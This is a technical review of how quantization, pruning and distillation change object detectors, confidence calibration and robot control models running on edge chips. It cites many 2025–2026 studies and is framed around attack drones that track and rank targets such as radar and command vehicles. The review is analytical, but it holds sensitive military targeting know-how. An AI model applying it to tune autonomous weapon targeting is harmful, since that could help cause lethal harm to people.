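In *Moving Like a Human*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) describe a tracker that lets a cheap drone follow a person. Its detector has only about 22,000 weights and runs on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a far weaker computer than a Jetson. They tested it on 300 drone clips to which they had added animated walkers, with 8,624 people to find in total.

| Version | AP, IoU of at least 0.25 | AP, IoU of at least 0.5 |
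|---|---|---|
| FP32 original | 0.702 | 0.441 |
| INT8, range from minimum and maximum | 0.694 | 0.434 |
| INT8, range from moving average | 0.361 | 0.063 |

Both INT8 versions come from the same trained weights and differ only in how their activation ranges were set. The version that performed badly used the software library's default.

The default method processes the sample pictures in batches and keeps a running estimate of the range. After each batch, it adds 95 percent of the old estimate to 5 percent of the new batch's range. If the largest value is usually 1 and one batch reaches 3, the estimate rises only to 1.1 and then drifts back toward 1. The device's chip clips any value above the final estimate.

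The rare large values mattered for this detector because one of its outputs is the logarithm of the box size. Most people in drone footage are far away and look small, so a large value means that someone is close to the camera. The moving average reduced the influence of these values, so they were clipped, and the chip drew boxes that were too small around the nearest people. If clipping makes both sides of a box 40 percent too short, the box covers 36 percent of the true one, which passes the 0.25 threshold but fails the 0.5 threshold. This probably explains why the score in the right-hand column fell so much further. On a drone that calculates distance from the width of the box, as Scaleout's does, a box 40 percent too narrow would make the target seem 67 percent farther away.

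More sample pictures don't solve the problem. Jafari and colleagues also tested a version that carries information from one frame to the next. It scored 0.548 before compression. With the moving average, it scored 0.274 after 40 sample clips and 0.228 after 100, because each ordinary batch pulled the estimate back toward the common case. A second fault was that the software had set the range for the carried-over information from zeros, which occur only at the start of a video. Fixing both faults brought the score to 0.543.

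They advise using the true minimum and maximum, but this can go wrong too. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, did so for DETR, a detector built on a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Shin took the ranges from 100 sample pictures, and DETR's mAP on 5,000 COCO pictures fell 43 percent, from 0.421 to 0.240. In a similar test on a Jetson, it fell 44 percent. Using floating point for the calculations usually blamed for such losses recovered less than half a point. Rounding only the backbone, the part that extracts features from the picture, lowered mAP to 0.265.

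A tool from the chipmaker DEEPX also rounded DETR's backbone, plus a little more of the network, and lost no accuracy (0.438 before and 0.439 after). It set the rounding range with a moving average. Shin concludes that this made the difference, because a single unusual picture can stretch a range set by the minimum and maximum. This cause is likely but not proven, because Shin ruled out other explanations instead of swapping the two methods within one tool, and the tests also differed in the number and size of the pictures.

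The two results are consistent if the extreme values played different roles in the two models. In the person tracker, they encoded the size of nearby people, so clipping them did great harm. In DETR, they were probably outliers, and widening the quantization range to include them did more harm than clipping would have. An engineer can't tell from a method's name which case applies, and neither failure produced an error message.

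Training with simulated rounding can restore lost accuracy, but the resulting model may still be worse than the FP16 version. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) reports that a bird classifier was only 16 percent accurate at INT8 after range-setting alone. Retraining raised accuracy to 89 percent, but the retrained model was slower and less accurate than the FP16 version. The developers also tried replacing parts of the network with ones that should be easier to round, but accuracy still fell to 15 percent at INT8. They deployed the FP16 version.

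### Coordinates and probabilities on one scale

Kaur and colleagues' cucumber detector worked at FP16, but when they rounded the whole network to INT8 for a Raspberry Pi 4, it detected nothing in any of 50 pictures. They got the same result on two computers and with two versions of the software. The INT8 file was about a quarter of its former size, and the model ran 2.4 times as fast.

The cause was the layout of the output. Many older detectors produce several overlapping boxes for each object, and a separate program then removes the duplicates. The cucumber detector, YOLO26n, is a newer kind that does this inside the network and returns a finished list. Each row contains a box's coordinates, which range from 0 to 640 pixels, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The list is a single tensor, and the software quantized all of it with a single scale.

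To cover 640 pixels at 8 bits, each step must be at least 640/255, or about 2.5. With a step of 2.5, rounding moves coordinates by at most 1.25 pixels, which has little effect on the boxes. But it also turns any value below 1.25 into zero. Confidences can't exceed 1, so they all become zero and no box passes the threshold. In practice the step was even larger, at 7.71, so a confidence of 0.85 was only 0.11 of a step.

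A range wide enough for the coordinates is always too coarse for the probabilities, so better range-setting can't help. Giving each channel of weights its own scale doesn't help either, because the conflict is in the output. Kaur and colleagues tried four strategies before they left the detection head, the last part of the network, at FP32. The detector then found every cucumber again and was still 1.37 times as fast as the original. The average error in measured length rose from 0.82 to 1.12 centimeters, but with only seven cucumbers this could be chance.

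Behbahani and colleagues ran into a similar failure with their waste detector, a YOLOv8n model. Its INT8 file returned sensible coordinates at all 8,400 positions where it looks for objects, but every class score was zero. A shared scale would produce this result, but they didn't establish the cause. The possibilities they list include range-setting, preprocessing, an unsupported operation and the software that ran the file.

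This layout causes the failure only if the software also quantizes the finished list with one scale, so a toolchain can avoid it by leaving the list in floating point. Dimitrovski and colleagues' fruit detectors belong to the same YOLO26 family and also return a finished list, yet they lost only a few points when TensorRT converted them to INT8.

One test picture is enough to reveal a detector that finds nothing. The person tracker with the wrong range is more dangerous because it still finds many people and could pass a quick demonstration.

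### Small, distant and camouflaged targets

A distant vehicle covers only a few pixels, so the network has little evidence for it and small errors in the box matter more. There is some direct evidence that compression reduces accuracy most for such objects. *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026) uses COCO and VisDrone, a set of pictures taken from drones, to test detectors that calculate entirely in integers. Rounding after training reduced accuracy substantially more on the drone pictures, and small objects had the largest drop at every model size. Accuracy on the drone pictures was already low before rounding. One version had a strict mAP of 0.464 on COCO but only 0.172 on VisDrone, and 0.077 for VisDrone's small objects. In Shin's test of DETR, the score for small objects fell by 77 to 85 percent, about twice the overall loss.

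Compression did a lot of damage overall in both cases. When it goes well, it doesn't necessarily make small objects harder to detect. In Jafari and colleagues' test clips, half of the people were less than 28 pixels tall, yet the good INT8 version came within a point of the original. The INT8 version found 80 percent of people between 32 and 72 pixels tall, 73 percent of those between 20 and 32, and 59 percent of those between 12 and 20. Since the two versions had nearly the same overall score, most of this decline is probably because small people are harder to see, not because of the rounding. The fruit detectors don't show a simple pattern either, since the strawberry detector had the highest score and lost the most points, while the apple detector had the lowest score and lost fewer.

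Jafari and colleagues also ran their INT8 tracker on 1,000 videos from the Telegram channel of the Ukrainian Drone Force, which is the closest any of these tests comes to a battlefield. The tracker found 71 percent of the people and had an AP of 0.462 at an IoU threshold of 0.25. A standard YOLOv8 nano detector found 38 percent and had an AP of 0.172. The two models have different designs, so the comparison doesn't measure how compression affects detection in wartime footage.

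Research on compressing camouflage detectors mostly concerns 4-bit and 2-bit formats. These networks mark the outline of a hidden object instead of drawing a box around it, and the standard test sets are mostly photographs of animals. *When W4A4 Breaks Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026) finds that simply rounding weights and activations to 4 bits often breaks the detected object into fragments or makes the output so nearly uniform that the object disappears into its surroundings. Stronger general methods recovered the rough shape but missed fine contours. The paper's own method came closest to the original model, especially along thin edges and where the object hardly stood out from the background. It cut the weights from 775 to 108 MB.

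*AxisQ* (2026) proposes another method for the same task and tests it on two networks and four sets of pictures. At 4 bits, the method matched or beat every other quantized version in all 40 comparisons. Its lead grew at 2 bits, so the choice of method matters more with fewer bits. The simple method's losses are worrying for a military user because camouflage leaves only a faint difference between target and background, which coarse rounding can erase.

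### Noise, blur and haze

Test pictures are usually sharp, but a drone's camera vibrates and has to work in haze and poor light. Karimov and colleagues simulated such conditions in the COCO pictures and measured how much of its score on the clean pictures each version lost. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for FP32 and the second is for INT8.

| YOLO12 size | Mild noise | Stronger noise | Blur |
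|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 24.5% / 29.4% | 59.3% / 60.6% | 13.1% / 13.2% |
| Small | 18.5% / 23.6% | 47.1% / 47.7% | 12.4% / 11.5% |
| Medium | 13.3% / 17.2% | 31.6% / 36.1% | 12.3% / 11.0% |
| Large | 12.0% / 18.4% | 29.7% / 30.0% | 11.6% / 11.7% |
| Extra-large | 11.1% / 12.5% | 27.2% / 34.7% | 11.9% / 15.1% |

The INT8 versions lost more accuracy under noise at every size, but there was no consistent difference under blur. Low contrast and heavy JPEG compression typically reduced accuracy by less than 2 percent. FP16 behaved almost exactly like FP32.

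These percentages don't include the accuracy that INT8 had already lost on clean pictures. With mild noise, the original nano model falls from 0.405 to about 0.306 and its INT8 copy from 0.333 to about 0.235, so the gap between them stays at about 7 points. For the large model, the same noise widens the gap from 2.7 to 5.6 points, so a test on clean pictures would have missed about half of the loss from compression.

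Karimov and colleagues tried to reduce the loss by setting the quantization ranges with an even mix of clean and degraded pictures, but found no consistent benefit. The largest model's loss under stronger noise shrank from 34.7 to 28.1 percent, but its score on clean pictures fell by 1.7 points. The medium model's loss under mild noise grew from 17.2 to 22.0 percent.

Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, ran a much larger experiment on a related task, counting the people in a picture. They tested 26 networks on four sets of pictures, 104 combinations in all, and applied 23 kinds of damage at three strengths. For each combination, they calculated the percentage by which the damage increased the counting error, and how much that percentage changed at lower precision. The median change was 0.04 percentage points at FP16 and 1.91 at INT8. The change was larger at INT8 than at FP16 in 102 of the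 104 combinations.

The shifts had no consistent direction, however. INT8 made the networks less sensitive to image damage in 60 combinations and more sensitive in 44, a split that could easily be chance. The largest shifts came with out-of-focus distant objects, noise, haze and video compression, all common in drone footage. On clean pictures, INT8 had a lower counting error than FP32 in 41 of the 104 combinations. One network's average error fell from 70.5 to 62.3 people, while another's rose from 76.0 to 91.4.

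Quantizing a detector to INT8 doesn't consistently make it more sensitive to degraded images, but the full-precision version's performance in haze is a poor guide to the INT8 version's. Image degradation usually increases error far more than quantization does. At full precision, defocus nearly doubled the counting error on average, and haze raised it by 84 percent.

### The same model on different chips

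A compiled detector is a sequence of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation or several merged ones on a particular chip. For each part of the network, the compiler looks for kernels that can handle the requested number format and usually picks the fastest. TensorRT does this by timing the candidates on the chip. Dimitrovski and colleagues therefore built their files on the Jetson instead of copying them from their desktop computer.

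If the chip has no suitable INT8 kernel for an operation, the compiler falls back to FP16 or FP32, or leaves the operation to the CPU. *Millisecond-Response Tracking and Gazing System for UAVs* (2025) describes this arrangement for a drone with a chip from the Chinese company Cambricon. The software cuts the network into segments, runs each as one merged operation on the chip, and copies data to and from the CPU only between segments.

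An "INT8 model" often mixes number formats. In Hasan and Peng's experiment, 16 of the 26 INT8 networks kept some operations at FP16 or FP32, because the software didn't support those operations at INT8 or because they were too sensitive to rounding. TensorRT inserts an extra step to convert the data between neighboring kernels that use different formats. Networks with many of these steps for their size gained the least speed, and INT8 was slower than FP16 in 17 of 104 measurements on a Jetson.

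Fallback also partly explains why DEEPX's tool did well with DETR. The compiler put only the backbone and one other block on the chip at INT8 and left the rest on the ordinary processor at FP32. The detector stayed accurate but took about a second per image, which is too slow for steering a drone. The processor accounted for 88 percent of that time.

Two chips running the same INT8 file can produce different predictions. Shin ran one image classifier, with identical scales, on several processors and compared their predictions for 1,000 pictures. At FP32, the predictions matched on every picture. At INT8, two processors matched on all 1,000 if they used the same integer kernels, but on only 958 to 965 if they didn't. The GPU and CPU of a single Jetson differed on 39 pictures. Accuracy hardly changed, because nearly as many predictions changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

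The difference arises after the multiplication. Adding up integer products is exact, so every chip gets the same sum. The kernel then scales the sum back to 8 bits, and different kernels round slightly differently when they do this. A value can end up one step higher on one chip than on another, and the difference carries into later layers. Earlier research on a single graphics processor had removed such disagreements by making every scale a power of two. When Shin tried this on two different processors, agreement fell from 958 pictures to 919 or 869, depending on how the scales were rounded.

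These figures come from one unit of each device and from a classifier with 1,000 categories, many of them similar. The outputs of a detector with five classes of vehicle might differ less often between devices. But a manufacturer that switches chips halfway through production can't assume that the drones will behave identically, even if they carry the same model file.

Some chips can't correctly run a model quantized with outside tools. DEEPX's compiler rejected the classifier's INT8 file. When Shin supplied the FP32 version and let the compiler quantize it, the classifier was 76.6 percent accurate. Qualcomm's Hexagon chip compiled and ran the INT8 file without an error, but it used its own scales instead of those in the file, and accuracy fell from 75 to 0.5 percent. Quantizing with Qualcomm's own tool brought accuracy back to 73.5 percent. The same INT8 file was 75.3 percent accurate on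 an ordinary desktop processor, so testing only there would not have revealed the problem.

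## Do the confidence scores still mean the same thing?

The scores may not mean the same thing after compression, which can change a model's confidence even where its answers stay the same. Some models become overconfident and others underconfident. Several studies find little change, and some find that compression improves calibration. Engineers can often correct the scores by refitting them on the compressed model, but the correction is only reliable in conditions like those in the refitting data. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers and language models rather than detectors.

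### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure how far a model departs from this, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sorted its predictions into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

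ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. For object detectors, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), a common version replaces accuracy with precision. An invented example with two bins of 100 detections each:

| Model | Correct, scored near 0.8 | Correct, scored near 0.6 | ECE |
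|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 |
| Fielded copy | 65 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.10 |

The copy's ECE is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.05, or 0.10.

Calibration can worsen without any loss of accuracy, although in this example the compressed copy also gets fewer detections right, 120 instead of 140. If compression raises the scores of weak detections, they join the 0.8 group and lower its share of correct answers, even though every box and label stays the same. With two classes, increasing the gap between the raw scores from 1.10 to 1.39 raises the confidence from 0.75 to 0.80 without changing the label.

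If compression shifts a model's confidence scores, a fixed threshold can let through a different set of detections. For example, if the compressed model adds 0.05 to every score, a threshold of 0.60 also admits detections the original scored between 0.55 and 0.60, but average precision stays the same.

Better calibration can also cause problems if the confidence threshold stays the same. Suppose the original model gives a score of 0.9 to a group of detections that are right 80 percent of the time, and the engineers set the threshold at 0.85. A compressed copy that scores the same detections at 0.8 is perfectly calibrated on them, but the drone will ignore them all.

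### How a drone uses the scores

Scaleout's published design sets a confidence threshold for resuming pursuit of a lost target, and it also uses confidence in three other ways. When the drone averages its estimates of a target's position, it gives more weight to detections with higher confidence. The formula that ranks targets uses each detection's class, number of sightings and confidence. The drone also stores the confidence of the last sighting to help decide whether the pursuit is still worthwhile.

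The position estimate is probably the least sensitive of these uses. If the weights are proportional to confidence, halving every score doesn't change the average. The estimate changes only if compression affects the scores unevenly, for instance by lowering those of distant views more than those of close ones.

Ranking and reacquisition are more sensitive. Suppose a drone ranks targets by 0.6 × priority + 0.4 × confidence, and compression lowers the confidence score for one vehicle by 0.05.

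| Target | Priority | Original's confidence | Ranking score | Copy's confidence | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar vehicle | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.760 | 0.65 | 0.740 |
| Command vehicle | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.748 | 0.82 | 0.748 |

The drone heads for the radar vehicle when it runs the original model and for the command vehicle when it runs the compressed copy, even though both models found both vehicles and labeled them correctly. If compression had lowered both confidence scores by 0.05, their order would have stayed the same.

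Suppose the drone loses its target, and the threshold for resuming pursuit is 0.60. When the vehicle reappears, the original model scores it 0.62, which would be enough to resume, but the copy scores it 0.57, so the drone keeps searching. A shift of 0.05 in the other direction could make the drone pursue a similar-looking truck that the original would have rejected.

### Vision models

Early work suggested that calibration and accuracy get worse together. Kuang and Wong (2023), in *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks*, quantized three small image classifiers and found that calibration got worse with fewer bits, and was worst with 4-bit activations. On one dataset, the classifier with the best calibration at FP32 became very poorly calibrated after quantization, so good calibration before quantization is weak evidence of good calibration afterward.

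Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021), in *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*, argue that overconfidence can protect accuracy during rounding, because it makes correct answers less likely to change. A network trained to give confidence scores that better match its accuracy might therefore lose more accuracy when compressed.

Later results are more mixed. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that match pictures to text descriptions. With 8-bit weights and activations, ECE fell in nearly 40 percent of about 20,000 test runs. The effect seemed to depend heavily on the training data. Models trained on curated pictures often became better calibrated, while ECE rose by 49 percent for models trained on noisy web data. Simulating the rounding during training lowered ECE by 5 percent overall compared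 with FP32.

*Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) shows that quantization can change a model's decisions more than the drop in accuracy would indicate. At INT8, the accuracy of the image classifier ViT-B/16 fell from 71.7 to 65.3 percent, and its AUC, the chance that a positive example scores higher than a negative one, fell from 0.772 to 0.732. F1, which combines precision with the share of positives found, fell from 61.3 to 23.7 percent, though with large differences between training runs. The ranking of examples worsened much less than the decisions did, so the scores had probably shifted relative to the cutoff. The paper suggests recalibrating after quantization.

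Pruning can have the same effect. In *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, Zhou (2026) switched off the least important units in part of a network that predicts collisions from dashcam video, without retraining it. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on dangerous clips and accuracy on harmless ones.

| Units kept | AUC | Balanced accuracy, cutoff 0.5 | Balanced accuracy, new cutoff | ECE | ECE after refitting |
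|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.793 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 0.158 | 0.069 |
| 80% | 0.785 | 0.695 | 0.709 | 0.106 | 0.071 |
| 50% | 0.753 | 0.575 | 0.677 | 0.236 | 0.064 |
| 20% | 0.416 | 0.489 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.034 |

With half its units removed, the network still ranked dangerous clips above harmless ones fairly well, but the spread of its raw scores shrank to a third of what it had been. The old cutoff of 0.5 no longer separated the clips properly, and choosing a new one recovered most of the lost performance.

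A lower ECE doesn't necessarily make a model's scores more useful. In the bottom row, the network with 20 percent of its units had less than half the original's calibration error, yet it ranked clips worse than chance. A model that always answers "50 percent" has an ECE of zero if half the clips are dangerous, but it is useless. Testers need to measure both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

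Retraining after pruning may prevent much of the damage. Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, pruned image classifiers by up to 70 percent and then retrained them. Removing individual weights lowered the calibration error at every level of pruning. Removing whole filters or channels didn't harm calibration up to 40 or 50 percent, and didn't raise the error substantially beyond that.

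Distillation doesn't affect calibration in a consistent way either. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that the standard method transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), small image classifiers learned from a larger model using blends of two pictures. They kept the larger model's calibration when it was good and were better calibrated than the larger model when it was overconfident.

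The closest evidence for detectors comes from Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*. They trained the same small YOLOv8 detector twice, once directly on road pictures and once with guidance from a larger detector, a method called distillation. At INT8, both versions had the same average precision and found about 42 percent of the objects, but 75 percent of the distilled version's detections were correct, compared with 65 percent for the other version. Karjol and Hanna call this a transfer of calibration. Their figures show fewer false alarms, but they didn't compare confidence with precision, so we can't tell whether detections scored 0.8 were correct 80 percent of the time. The advantage also disappeared when they gave the ordinary training labels more weight.

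### Language models

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found that quantizing language models to 8 and 4 bits generally changed their calibration only slightly, improving it in some models and worsening it in others. Confidence sometimes changed more, as in a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B whose average confidence fell by 13 percent on one task and 11 percent on another.

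*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured 80 changes in expected calibration error (ECE) across eight small models. Only 11 were clearly different from zero, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and they had no consistent direction. The two largest losses in calibration came from the models leaning more toward one answer, which is different from general overconfidence and may need a different fix.

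Other models change much more. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), the ECE of a model with 0.6 billion weights rose from 0.182 at 16 bits to 0.332 at 4 bits, because its accuracy fell while its confidence stayed high. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Proskurina and colleagues, which found that 4-bit rounding lowered confidence in correct answers and raised calibration error. The effect was strongest where the original model was already unsure.

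Pruning and distillation can also distort the scores. Removing attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another, worsened the calibration of the Mistral and Llama models in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026). In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a large model was 74.5 percent confident on average but only 44.7 percent accurate. A small model distilled from its answers was 48 percent confident and 26.6 percent accurate. When the small model learned instead from better-calibrated probabilities extracted from the large model's internal activations, it was 35.5 percent confident and 29.4 percent accurate.

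A student model can also be underconfident. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that as the teacher gets larger, the student increasingly understates its confidence when it is unsure.

### Refitting the scores on the copy

The usual repair is temperature scaling. The software divides the raw scores z by a single number T, the temperature, before it converts them to probabilities:

confidence = max softmax(z / T)

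Softmax is the standard formula for turning raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Dividing the scores by a temperature T above 1 before applying softmax lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. To find T, engineers run the compressed model on labeled examples not used for training and choose the value that makes its probabilities best fit the correct answers. This doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. For a detector that scores each class separately, they can use the related formula σ(a × z + b), where z is the raw score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and fit both a and b.

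For the invented copy in the first table, setting a to 1/2.24 and b to 0 turns a score of 0.80 into 0.65 and a score of 0.60 into 0.545, almost exactly the share of detections at each score that were correct. If the drone's threshold is 0.70, it will now ignore detections that the copy used to score 0.80. That is right if the threshold was meant to require 70 percent reliability, but the drone will act on fewer targets.

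Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce one image classifier's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. The method also works on many quantized models. After Bouguerra and colleagues retuned the scale of their fully quantized models, the average ECE was 1.1 percent, compared with 6.9 percent for the FP32 originals. The comparison favors the quantized models, though, because the originals kept the scale from their training.

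Engineers have to fit the temperature or threshold on the compressed copy, since one fitted on the original may not suit the copy's scores. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) refitted the threshold for accepting an answer separately at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and the measured risk stayed below the 10 percent target each time. Minimizing calibration error is a poor way to choose a detector's threshold. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024), it can give a value near 1.0, which discards almost every detection.

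Refitting can't bring back information that compression destroyed. If the compressed model gives a tank and a truck the same raw scores, no temperature setting can separate them. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) makes this point about pruned language models. Kuang and Wong found that temperature scaling couldn't repair some of their 4-bit classifiers. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends protecting close decisions earlier, by choosing suitable sample inputs for setting the quantization ranges.

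### When conditions change

Temperature scaling relies on the refitting examples resembling the inputs the model will receive later. Engineers who refit a detector's temperature on pictures taken in clear summer weather learn how often a score of 0.8 is right in those conditions. In fog, the detector may be wrong more often at the same score, but the software will still apply the temperature fitted to the summer pictures.

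This effect can be much larger than that of compression. In the tests by Mitra and colleagues, the heaviest image damage raised ECE by more than 400 percent, whether or not they had pruned the classifier. Bouguerra and colleagues' quantized models also kept their calibration better when the refitting data was a curated set of pictures rather than a noisier one. A single temperature may not suit every detection even within one picture, because detectors are generally less well calibrated near the edges than in the middle.

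These limits matter for Scaleout's drone, which flew in fog that the company says challenged its detection models. The company also expects arctic conditions, camouflage and new kinds of target to degrade a detector that nobody updates. Updating can help, but engineers then have to refit the updated detector's confidence scores using labeled pictures from those same conditions.

### What an operator would misjudge

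Scaleout's system can send detections and their confidence to the map software that the ground team uses, so people may act on the scores too. An operator who trained with the original model in the first table has learned that 80 out of 100 detections near 0.8 are real. With the copy, only 65 are real, but the screen shows the same score, so the operator would trust too many false detections. If the copy were underconfident, the operator would dismiss real vehicles. Either error is hard to notice during a mission, because the team often can't check what the drone saw.

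Refitting the scores can also mislead someone who has adapted to the old ones. An operator who has learned to treat a score of 0.80 from an overconfident copy as about 0.65 may see 0.65 after the refitting and discount it again.

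## Does a compressed control model still steer the same way?

At 8 bits, a compressed control model usually completes about as many tasks as the original, and the best methods manage this at 4 or even 2 bits. The compressed model's movements still differ from the original's, and rounding a single sensitive layer can ruin a model that otherwise tolerates compression well. Nearly all of this evidence comes from robot arms, most of them simulated. Compressed models fly drones, but no published flight test seems to compare a model with its own compressed copy.

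### When outputs come back as inputs

A control model turns what a robot senses into movements. For example, a small drone's model might take camera images and output a turning rate and a speed. A vision-language-action model also takes an instruction in words. It typically combines a vision part, a language model and an action head, which produces the movements. Scaleout's drone instead uses AI only to detect objects, and ordinary programs do the steering.

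In a test on stored pictures, a mistake on one picture has no effect on the next. A control model's mistake moves the robot, so the next picture comes from a slightly different place. Let e(t) be how far the robot is from where the original model would have taken it, d the new error that compression adds at each step, and a the fraction of the old error that remains after the robot has reacted to it:

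e(t+1) = a × e(t) + d

With d = 0.1 and no error at the start, the result depends almost entirely on a:

| a | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.99 | Settles at 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 3.95 | Settles at 10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | Keeps growing |
| 1.1 | 1.59 | 116 | Grows ever faster |

When a is below 1, the error settles at d / (1 − a), where each correction removes as much as compression adds. In a real robot, a changes with the situation, and compression can change it too by making the model react more weakly or strongly when it is off course. Raising a from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the final error even if d stays the same.

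Comparing single outputs on recorded inputs measures only d. Whether the robot completes its task also depends on a and on how much error the task tolerates. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) compared quantized copies of the vision-language-action model π0.5 whose average action errors ranged from 0.2 to 3.6 percent. All of them completed about 97 percent of the simulated tasks, except that one copy crashed on one type of chip program when a value exceeded the FP16 maximum. The action errors did not predict this crash.

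Errors may also build up in some directions but not others. *DyQ-VLA* (2026) reports that quantization spreads out a robot's position errors but makes its rotation errors accumulate over a run.

### A two-armed robot on an entry-level Jetson

In *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget*, Singh, Samuel and colleagues (2026) ran a control model on a Jetson Orin Nano Super. Two small arms had to lift a beanbag together, carry it to a marked zone and let go. The model has 53 million weights, uses images from three cameras as input and learned from 100 human demonstrations. The team compiled it with TensorRT and tested each version 20 times.

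| Version | Time per prediction | File size | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 114 ms | 197 MB | 19 of 20 |
| FP16 | 17.9 ms | 71.1 MB | 18 of 20 |
| INT8 | 12.7 ms | 70.4 MB | 19 of 20 |

The INT8 file is hardly smaller than the FP16 one because TensorRT quantized only the vision part. All 145 transformer layers fell back to FP16, so the trials did not test how this model behaves when its transformer runs at INT8. If a later toolchain could quantize those layers, it would produce a quite different model with the same "INT8" label.

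Each action consists of 12 numbers. In 30 recorded frames, the largest difference between the INT8 and FP32 outputs for any one number was 17 percent of that number's range in the training data. The average difference over all 12 numbers was only 0.23 percent of their ranges.

Singh and colleagues suggest that feedback may have absorbed the errors, but the arms had little chance to correct themselves because the model predicts 100 movements at a time, and the arms carry them out for ten seconds before it observes the scene again. A better explanation is probably that the arms can grasp the beanbag in many ways. The team wouldn't expect an error of 17 percent to be harmless if the arms had to insert a rigid part into a tight hole.

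Twenty trials also can't distinguish much. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for a success rate p in n trials, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The original model succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 76 to 99 percent for its success rate. The INT8 version succeeded in 18, which gives an interval of 70 to 97 percent. The INT8 version would have had to fail seven times for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level under Fisher's exact test, a common significance test.

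### Which parts are sensitive

In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 94,574 simulated episodes with four vision-language-action models. Most of the tests used LIBERO, a standard set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The table gives the average percentage success rate across LIBERO's four task groups after simple rounding of nearly the whole model.

| Model | Original | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 4-bit weights and activations |
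|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 98 | 0 |
| π0 | 75 | 74 | 70 | 72 | 68 | 56 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 97 | 90 | 29 | 26 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 98 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 0 |

OpenVLA-OFT's collapse with 8-bit activations came from the last layer of its action head, which outputs the movement directly. This layer has only 28,672 of the model's more than 7 billion weights. On one group of tasks, rounding just this layer to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations lowered success from 100 to 18 percent. Leaving only this layer unrounded raised average success across all four groups from 26 to 97 percent. In π0.5, however, rounding the output layer lowered success by only 2 points, even with 4-bit activations, so leaving the last layer unrounded isn't a general solution.

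Testing parts of a model separately can also be misleading. In π0.5's action head, rounding one group of layers to 4-bit weights and activations lowered success by 1 point and rounding another lowered it by 5.5, but rounding both lowered it by 97.5. Rounding more layers then raised success, from 7 percent with 126 layers rounded to 70.5 percent with all 167. Action errors on recorded observations showed the same reversal, so it came from the calculation rather than from feedback. Adjusting the scales and ranges with data from two sample episodes prevented the collapse in π0.5, but a similar adjustment to all of π0 lowered its success from 61 to about 10 percent.

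Xu and colleagues also ran 1,200 trials on a real arm, using versions of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT that they had retrained for it. At 8 bits, with or without rounded activations, success stayed within 6 points of the original. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, success was only 14 to 32 percent, although π0.5 had lost nothing with that format in simulation. For OpenVLA-OFT, 8-bit weights and activations worked on the real arm but had ruined it in simulation. The tasks and the retraining also differed, so the simulator may not be the cause. But a format that is safe for one version of a model may not be safe after retraining, which matters for drones whose models change often.

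### Unfamiliar scenes and drift

LIBERO is so easy for current models that some of the damage from compression doesn't show in the scores, so Bukhari and colleagues also used LIBERO-plus, which changes the camera position, the lighting, the wording of the instruction and other conditions. Copies with 8-bit weights matched the originals for all four models tested, and copies made with general-purpose 4-bit methods matched them for three. Two methods designed specifically for vision-language-action models, ActQuant and QuantVLA, did worse. At 4 bits they lowered scores by 2.3 to 4.9 points on LIBERO-plus but by at most 1.3 on ordinary LIBERO. Under the strongest changes, one original model succeeded in 56 percent of tasks and its QuantVLA copy in 44 percent.

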